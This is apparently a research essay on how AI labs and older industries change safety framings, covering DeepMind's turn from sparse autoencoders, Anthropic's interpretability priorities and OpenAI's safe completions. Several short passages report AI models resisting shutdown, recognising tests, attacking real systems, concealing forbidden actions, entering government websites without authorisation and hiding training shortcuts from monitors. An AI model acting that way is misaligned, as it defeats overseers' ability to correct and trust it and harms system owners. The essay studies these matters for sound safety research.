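Dan Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. He blamed a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah for letting one approach dominate for years. Earlier in 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott had argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole field rested on a flawed assumption. They described DeepMind's March decision as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability, although Smith and colleagues had cut back only on basic research into autoencoders.

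Hendrycks deserves credit for an early warning, but other sceptics were less certain. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from late 2023, one participant thought current work was very far from useful. They also thought it was hard to be confident that a new field would fail, and had become somewhat more hopeful after seeing results from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. People could therefore foresee that autoencoders might disappoint, but had no strong grounds for ruling out success.

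The team could have found this out sooner. Linear probes already existed, and one commenter on the negative results recalled experiments from 2023 in which simple methods had done well, though these had appeared only as one figure in a longer paper. Nanda and colleagues say they made "significant tactical errors" and admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, are biased towards intellectually exciting techniques. This bias may have delayed the comparison, which would be a mild case of resistance. Once the team had the results, it acted on them.

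Hendrycks did not show that deference to Olah caused the delay, although several experts McLean interviewed also complained of deference in the field. If Hendrycks is right about the culture, the new approach could also spread through deference, since Nanda is another of the field's leading figures.

### When the score replaces understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different problem. If researchers judge all interpretability work by safety results, they may drop work that increases understanding but doesn't raise a score. This is because methods that use a model's internals take more resources than simple ones and still have to beat them on the same task. One of the essay's examples is a tool in which one language model describes another's activations in words. It could be useful for monitoring, but its users can't tell which part of an activation led to a description,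 and it may describe things the activations don't represent.

The announcement had offered the partial answer that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers had to discover it. But Nanda and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the investigators received data that included some of the suspicious training documents. Some of the successful approaches amounted to an elaborate text search, so people could succeed without much understanding, even though the task was designed to measure it.

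The team advises researchers to avoid this kind of error by continuing to ask how a proxy task might differ from the real goal. That advice may be hard to follow once a project will be dropped unless it scores well on the proxy. The team had already spent months reducing reconstruction error, which was also a proxy.

### Why the team could change when it did

Several circumstances made the change easier for this team than for the safety teams described earlier. The team got clear feedback quickly. Its members had predicted that autoencoders would do better on new data, and an experiment they had designed themselves showed the reverse, so they could not easily dismiss the result as an outsider's misunderstanding.

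The team also had linear probes and steering as working alternatives, and Kuhn argued that scientists rarely abandon a paradigm until they have a replacement. Both methods use a model's activations, so team members could keep applying most of what they knew, which weakens a competency trap.

AI models had also changed. By 2025 they recognised tests and sometimes resisted being shut down, so researchers could study behaviour that had been mostly hypothetical. Models also reasoned at length and used software tools, and many older interpretability techniques worked poorly on them when they did. The team's old skills were losing some of their value just as new problems appeared, and an organisation has least to lose by changing its research question at such a time.

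The change happened in stages and under the same leader. Between the two announcements, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. When he and his colleagues gave up complete reverse-engineering at the end of the year, they were extending a position he had already taken publicly.

Most of this comes from the team's own account, and people tend to remember their decisions as more reasoned than they were. The new approach also suits Google, because linear probes could monitor its products cheaply. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed direction to prove their usefulness to the company, and say they are largely free to pursue long-term goals. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the published experiments would be a good reason to cut back on autoencoders whatever Google wanted.

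### Interpretability at the leading labs in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, he hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had focused mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research on how models think and generalise.

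One of Lindsey's reasons is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its text may miss what it is doing. Another is that Anthropic needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real systems or tried to conceal forbidden actions. Both reasons would apply even if sparse autoencoders had worked. But Lindsey had commented on a draft of DeepMind's announcement, so the two teams did not reach their conclusions independently.

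The first reason also complicates DeepMind's fourth rule. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but this will work less often if models stop writing down the reasoning that matters. Anthropic is still developing ways to look inside models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that identifies the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. They judged the tool by how reliably it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, a test closer to a proxy task than to reconstruction error.

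OpenAI may be moving towards the ambitious aim. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the company had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

Cammarata thinks the field misread the evidence for superposition. An early image model helped persuade researchers that superposition occurs, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. He also says that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers can study networks directly, and sparse autoencoders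 were meant to separate features that were mostly separate already.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and his employer would benefit if it were true. Understanding most of a network's neurons one at a time is also not the same as explaining how they produce a particular decision. But if his results hold up, DeepMind's experiments showed only that one method of reverse-engineering had failed, and the team may have given up the larger aim too early. One test, in keeping with the team's own rules, would be whether Cammarata's approach can beat linear probes and steering on the same tasks.

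## What has helped organisations adopt a new framing

OpenAI widened its definition of safety after its users complained in public, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its research question after an experiment. Two cases can't show which circumstances mattered, but older industries provide more cases, and these suggest six conditions that make a new framing easier to adopt: a visible failure, a better alternative that already works, a test for which the old and new framings predict different results, dissent that can affect decisions, new people, and support from leaders. Most of the evidence comes from case studies written by people who already knew the outcome, and every condition has a counterexample.

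### A failure that everyone can see

In the early 1960s, the American car industry's standard answer to road deaths was engineering, education and enforcement. Engineering meant road design, and the other two meant improving drivers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that this answer covered only things carmakers did not control.

Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* drew attention to the "second collision", in which the people inside a car hit its interior. In this account, the car was partly the cause of the injuries, and the remedies included seat belts, which manufacturers could fit. Nader also counted harm to pedestrians, which the industry and its regulators had dismissed. Everyone could already see the crashes, but that alone had not changed the framing until Nader offered a different explanation of the injuries. A chatbot company can likewise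 blame a crisis on a vulnerable user until somebody shows how its product contributed.

Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from disasters such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and blame operators or users for accidents. At Chernobyl, for example, managers delayed a safety test far into the night so that the plant could keep supplying power to factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift then did not recognise that the reactor was in a dangerous state.

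These lessons are plausible, but a collection of disasters can't show how much each factor matters. Many organisations rush and suppress bad news without a disaster, and a proper comparison would include them. Kroll and colleagues also have a framing of their own to promote. They ask others to widen a framing, but they reject questions about hypothetical future AI, especially when these draw attention away from harm in existing systems. By late 2026, AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation, so some dangers that once sounded hypothetical had begun to appear in real systems.

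A failure can also make an organisation more rigid. *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2008) cites research on newspapers facing competition from the internet. Threatened organisations usually funded the new technology but held more tightly to their existing ways of working. After a scandal, an AI company might likewise double its safety team but have the new staff write test prompts just as the existing staff do.

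Outside shocks sometimes help. B.F. Goodrich, a tyre maker, eventually became an aerospace company, and O'Reilly and Tushman attribute this partly to the shortage of natural rubber during the Second World War and to the company's entry into chemicals. But the shortage left Goodrich little choice, whereas a company whose chatbot gives embarrassing replies can usually fix those replies and otherwise continue as before.

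### A better alternative that already works

Polaroid, the American company that dominated instant photography, had a better alternative, digital imaging, in its own laboratories but failed to build a business on it. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) argue that managers' understanding of the business directed what Polaroid searched for and which abilities it developed.

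Gavetti retold Polaroid's story in the Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. Polaroid's managers believed that technological breakthroughs create their own markets and that a photography company makes its money on film. The company sold cameras at or below cost and earned high margins on the film, as a razor company does on blades.

Their faith in technology helped the company explore digital imaging. Polaroid set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 the field took more than 40% of its research and development budget, according to *Polaroid*, Davies's MIT lecture slides, which draw on the study. By 1993 the group had a working prototype of a megapixel digital camera for consumers, arguably the first in the world.

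But a digital camera uses no film. The group thought digital cameras were the future of photography, while senior managers would not give up a business model based on film. The group had to work on a digital X-ray machine instead, which flopped. Polaroid did not release its PDC-2000 digital camera until 1996, at a price of roughly $3,000 to $5,000. A year later, more than 90% of its revenue still came from established products, and digital imaging had lost $120–130 million. The company went bankrupt in 2001.

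Polaroid was therefore willing to adopt a new technology but not a new idea of how to make money. This fits the studies of airlines and computer makers, which suggested that successful organisations add new tasks readily but change their working methods slowly. An AI company could similarly fund research on emotional dependence for years while judging each finding by whether it raised the share of acceptable replies.

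The managers had some grounds for their position. Polaroid's sales had grown by 23% a year for about three decades, and selling cameras might never have replaced the profits from film. Former Polaroid employees later developed a special paper for printing pictures from digital cameras and phones, so selling consumables still had some value. Gavetti told the story to warn health-care executives about rigid thinking, and he chose a company that had failed. The usual explanation of Kodak's failure is also open to question. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (2023) notes that most accounts blame inertia, and contrasts this with the half-century Kodak spent exploring digital technology.

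Still, O'Reilly and Tushman say that established companies that fail in such transitions almost always have the technology they need, as Polaroid did. Firestone, for instance, knew how to make radial tyres but could not adjust to the market for them.

OpenAI had more success with safe completions, an alternative it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Refusal training had taught earlier models to judge whether a request was harmful, then answer or refuse. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives, and the model can't tell which from the question.

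With safe completions, developers judge the answer instead. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), they first train the model on examples of reasoning about a written safety policy. They then use reinforcement learning to reward helpfulness and penalise unsafe content, with larger penalties for more severe content. The model can also be rewarded for indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work, with the reward equal to helpfulness minus twice the severity.

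| Reply to the firework question | Helpfulness | Severity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General safety advice and a referral to a licensed supplier | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Detailed ignition instructions | 1 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

Training would favour the middle reply whatever the user intended. A model limited to refusing or answering in full would never have considered it.

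The harm in the framing is still that a model might help somebody do damage, but OpenAI changed the cause, the remedy and the measure. The cause is now dangerous detail in an answer rather than a malicious request. The remedy now includes partial answers, and the measure is how harmful and how helpful the answer is.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 was safer than the refusal-trained model o3 on requests with unclear intent, made less severe mistakes, and was much more helpful. Other differences between the models may partly explain these results, but OpenAI saw the same pattern in its own controlled experiments.

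OpenAI attributes the change to a weakness in refusal training, not to an incident. Its results suggest why it could act without one. The new approach made the product both safer and more useful, so safety and product staff both had a reason to want it, whereas Polaroid's digital camera threatened that company's main source of profit. The new approach also used kinds of training OpenAI was already good at, so a competency trap was less of an obstacle. People who preferred refusals had little reason to object to comparing answers by how harmful and how helpful they were.

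Other framings may be less convenient. A company that took the relationship framing seriously might have to accept fewer return visits. Safe-completion training also still evaluates one reply at a time. The man who asked about his antidepressants might now get an explanation of why stopping suddenly is dangerous and a suggestion to call his doctor. That is better than a bare refusal, but he would still be talking to the chatbot every night.

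A good alternative can also improve the old framing without replacing it. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for steering a model's replies while it runs, adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. Developers can therefore make refusals more helpful and still treat the request as the source of the danger.

### A test on which the framings disagree

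Supporters of the forbidden-content and relationship framings measure different things, so most tests will satisfy only one side. To decide between the framings, a company needs to measure an outcome that both sides consider harmful but predict differently, such as users stopping their medication without asking a doctor.

Suppose a company gives its best replies about medication to 20,000 heavy users. It randomly assigns half of them to a changed design, with no memory of past conversations and a less intimate persona. If the harm comes from bad replies, it should almost disappear in both groups. If it comes from users trusting the chatbot more than their doctors, it should persist among users of the current design and fall among the others. The two sides might write down these predictions:

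| Users who stop medication without asking a doctor, per 10,000 | Current design | Changed design |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden-content framing | 2 | 2 |
| Relationship framing | 16 | 5 |

The two sides could agree in advance that eight or more cases under the current design would count against the forbidden-content framing. Eight or more cases would occur only about 0.1% of the time if that framing's prediction were right, and fewer than eight would occur about 1% of the time if the relationship framing's prediction were right. If both groups had about 16 cases, neither side would have predicted the result, and the company would need a third explanation.

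The test is expensive because the harm is rare, and the company would have to ask users about their health. But nobody would receive worse replies than before, and the result would be hard for either side to dismiss. When the interpretability team's own prediction about sparse autoencoders failed, that result was also hard to dismiss.

A test can mislead if it measures a stand-in for the harm. Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare model meant to identify the patients who most needed extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. The developers could have kept improving its cost predictions without noticing the problem, which a comparison with patients'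 actual health would have revealed.

Training can also make a measure of a problem unreliable. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a model openly discussed fewer of its shortcuts but increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the model was improving, so researchers also had to look for unmentioned ones to tell whether it was behaving better or just disclosing less.

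People can reject the result of even a good test. A stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the core assumptions of the risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss, its depositors panicked, and it collapsed. Agreeing in advance on what a result would mean makes it harder to avoid an unwelcome result this way, though managers who control the model can still revise it.

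### Whether new research norms would help

Better standards of evidence might make such tests more common. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed eight principles and a scoring guide that journals, funders and laboratories could use. The central idea is that a claim of safety needs stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. Average performance is not enough, because a safety claim has to rule out rare failures.

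This could help people who propose a new framing. At present, a team with 99% acceptable replies can ask its critics to prove that something is still wrong. Under the proposed norms, the team would have to explain why the remaining 1% is tolerable and why its prompts cover the serious ways the chatbot could hurt someone. Taken too far, the same demand would stop every release, since no finite set of tests can prove that a general-purpose system is safe. Navaie accepts this and says the norms would make claims easier to check but not certify any system.

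The evidence that the field needs these norms is still preliminary. Navaie scored ten alignment papers on five markers:

| Marker | Papers that met it |
|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risks or limitations | 9 |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Meets the standard for openness | 1 |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 |
| Cites an independent check of its main claim | 0 |

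Navaie considers the last result the most informative and argues that independent checks can't be common. But researchers usually replicate a study after it has come out, so the original paper can't cite the replication. The marker mainly detects checks completed before publication and would miss experiments like those that later exposed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Navaie also scored all ten papers alone. A study of at least 30 papers with a second scorer is under way, but it will also miss later replications unless the researchers search for them.

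In a separate exercise on eight papers, the scoring guide produced an agreement score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests that people can apply the guide consistently, but it doesn't show that papers with high scores lead to safer systems.

Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can turn into "expensive but meaningless rituals", and say there is little research on whether the many existing schemes for documenting AI improve safety. Navaie proposes seven mechanisms to prevent gaming, and recognises that researchers who adopt the norms when others don't may be at a disadvantage, because a paper that lists its weaknesses can look worse than one that hides them.

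The norms would be most useful for testing claims within an existing framing. A content team could publish its thousand prompts, report its worst results and invite an outside laboratory to repeat the test without ever asking whether single replies were the right thing to study. To prompt a reframing, reviewers would need to ask which harms a paper left out, as well as how well it measured the ones it chose.

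### Dissent that can affect a decision

Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in temperatures below the rockets' design limits raised the risk of failure. They had no power to stop the launch, and it went ahead because of pressure at NASA and at the contractor that employed them.

Some organisations try to encourage dissent by appointing a devil's advocate. Kroll and colleagues report that experiments with this role have found limited effects when the dissent isn't authentic or when others see it as a formality. They conclude that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence. They also argue that an organisation should decide in advance which concerns will be decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again before each launch.

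Large internet companies do something like this to keep their services running. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Engineers call this allowance the error budget. If failures use it up, the team delays new features until the service is reliable again. Senior managers can often overrule the delay, but to discourage this, the practice requires them to take part in a written review of what happened.

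Kroll and colleagues attribute the success of error budgets to leaders who committed to them before the pressure to launch began. It also helps that outages are easy to count and cost the company money. A chatbot company could set a similar limit on unacceptable replies about self-harm. OpenAI's reports on its chat models do not state such a limit. But a budget can protect only what the company already measures. Someone who thinks the measure is wrong needs a different power, such as being able to delay a launch for two weeks while somebody runs a new test. The company would lose time whenever the critic was mistaken, so it would have to limit how often anyone could use this power.

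Whose framing prevails depends on more than formal rights. In 2002, when the future of fibre optics was in doubt after the internet bubble burst, the management researcher Sarah Kaplan observed managers at a large communications equipment manufacturer. They disagreed about where the market was going and which projects made sense. Each tried to make their view the company's view by connecting it to what colleagues cared about and building support. The managers who did this most skilfully shaped the view that prevailed.

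Kaplan calls these disputes framing contests. In her account, people use frames to justify decisions that the powerful have already made, but they can also gain power by winning a contest, and uncertainty gives newcomers a chance to do so. The study covers a single company, but it suggests that persuasive supporters can get a company to adopt a new framing whether or not it is sound, and that a sound framing might fail without them.

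### New people and separate units

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a person's blood by shining light through the skin. Most of these devices are far less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had measured the error and judged it acceptable, but that judgement has since changed. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a formal alert. Kroll and colleagues note that Black engineers, who make up 5% of engineers in the United States, did much of the work that exposed the problem.

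The example fits the role of newcomers in March's simulation. But it is one case, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the link between diversity and safety needs more empirical study. New people also need to arrive early enough to influence how the problem is framed. A study cited by Kroll and colleagues found that AI companies in the United States usually consulted outsiders late in development, mostly about commercially relevant concerns.

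Newcomers may have more effect in a unit of their own. O'Reilly and Tushman recommend that a company put new work in a separate unit with its own staff, measures and culture, and connect it to the old business through senior managers. They call the ability to run both "ambidexterity". At *USA Today* in the late 1990s, for example, the website and the printed newspaper were separate units. Their editors met every day to divide up the news, and senior managers decided together whether to invest in web technology or printing presses.

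A study of 22 attempts at innovation in 13 companies found that this arrangement produced better results than keeping the work in existing departments, using teams drawn from several departments, or setting up an independent company. Existing products also did better. Switching to the arrangement was also associated with more innovation, which makes it less likely that the results were better only because well-managed companies chose it. But the sample was small, and Tushman was one of the researchers. Another study, of 300 small companies, found that those pursuing both efficiency and flexibility did worse than those with a single strategy.

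In the one exception among the 22 attempts, a new technology was going to replace the old one completely, and a simpler arrangement worked better. Mettler-Toledo, a Swiss maker of scientific scales, ran its mechanical and electronic businesses as independent units that shared only a sales force, and closed the mechanical one when customers had switched to electronic scales.

The relationship framing adds to a chatbot company's existing safety work without replacing it, because the company must still prevent dangerous replies however it treats heavy users. That favours a separate unit with strong links to senior leaders. Without those links, the unit's findings may not affect the company's decisions. OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance in early 2025 but had not made that research part of its release process. The unit would also need its own measure of success.

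### Support from leaders

Leaders decide whether such a unit survives. Andy Grove, then Intel's chief executive, dismissed a successful side business as a "distraction" from microprocessors, but it became an important source of revenue when microprocessor sales later flattened. O'Reilly and Tushman contrast Polaroid with NCR, a maker of business equipment that adapted to electronics, and credit NCR's senior managers with much of the difference. These comparisons may exaggerate what leaders can do, because people tend to credit managers with a company's success and blame them for its failure.

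O'Reilly and Tushman also recommend that leaders be prepared to remove managers who keep opposing the new arrangement. The publisher of *USA Today* replaced five of his seven senior managers, and the contact lens maker Ciba Vision replaced 60% of its senior team. Removing opponents may speed up change, but it conflicts with the case for protecting dissent. If a company removes everyone who doubts a new safety framing, few people will be left to notice if it is wrong.

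O'Reilly and Tushman want leaders to encourage argument. At Analog Devices, a maker of electronic components, the chief executive built a soundproof room where managers could scream at each other. A safety team could similarly allow open argument before a decision and expect cooperation afterwards, provided that opponents of the decision keep their jobs and can reopen the question when new evidence appears.

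Some organisations change without direction from the top. Over 50 years, Hewlett-Packard moved from scientific instruments to small computers and then to printers. O'Reilly and Tushman attribute this to a culture of independent divisions, which split whenever they grew beyond 1,200 people, rather than to any plan by senior managers. They add that stricter financial controls and a more centralised culture later destroyed the company's ability to change in this way.

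The table below rates six conditions on whether they help an organisation adopt a new framing. None of them guarantees that the new framing is better, though a discriminating test comes closest because its results can also count against that framing.

| Condition | Case in favour | Counterexample | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | OpenAI widened its definition of safety after the 2025 sycophancy complaints | The car industry blamed crashes on drivers and roads | Moderate that it draws attention, weak that it changes the framing |
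| Better working alternative | OpenAI replaced refusals with safe completions | Polaroid had a digital camera but kept its film business model | Moderate, especially when the alternative also suits the business |
| Discriminating test | Google DeepMind's interpretability team acted on its failed prediction | A failed stress test led Silicon Valley Bank to change its risk model's assumptions | Moderate, from few but detailed cases |
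| Protected dissent | Error budgets let engineers delay new features | Challenger's engineers warned of the danger, and NASA launched anyway | Moderate that dissent without power fails, weak that dissent with power changes framings |
| New people | Outsiders entered some scientific fields after a leading researcher died | Other fields stayed closed after a similar death | Moderate for academic fields, weak for companies |
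| Leadership support | *USA Today* and NCR adapted under committed managers | Hewlett-Packard changed without a plan from the top | Moderate for business strategy, weak for safety |
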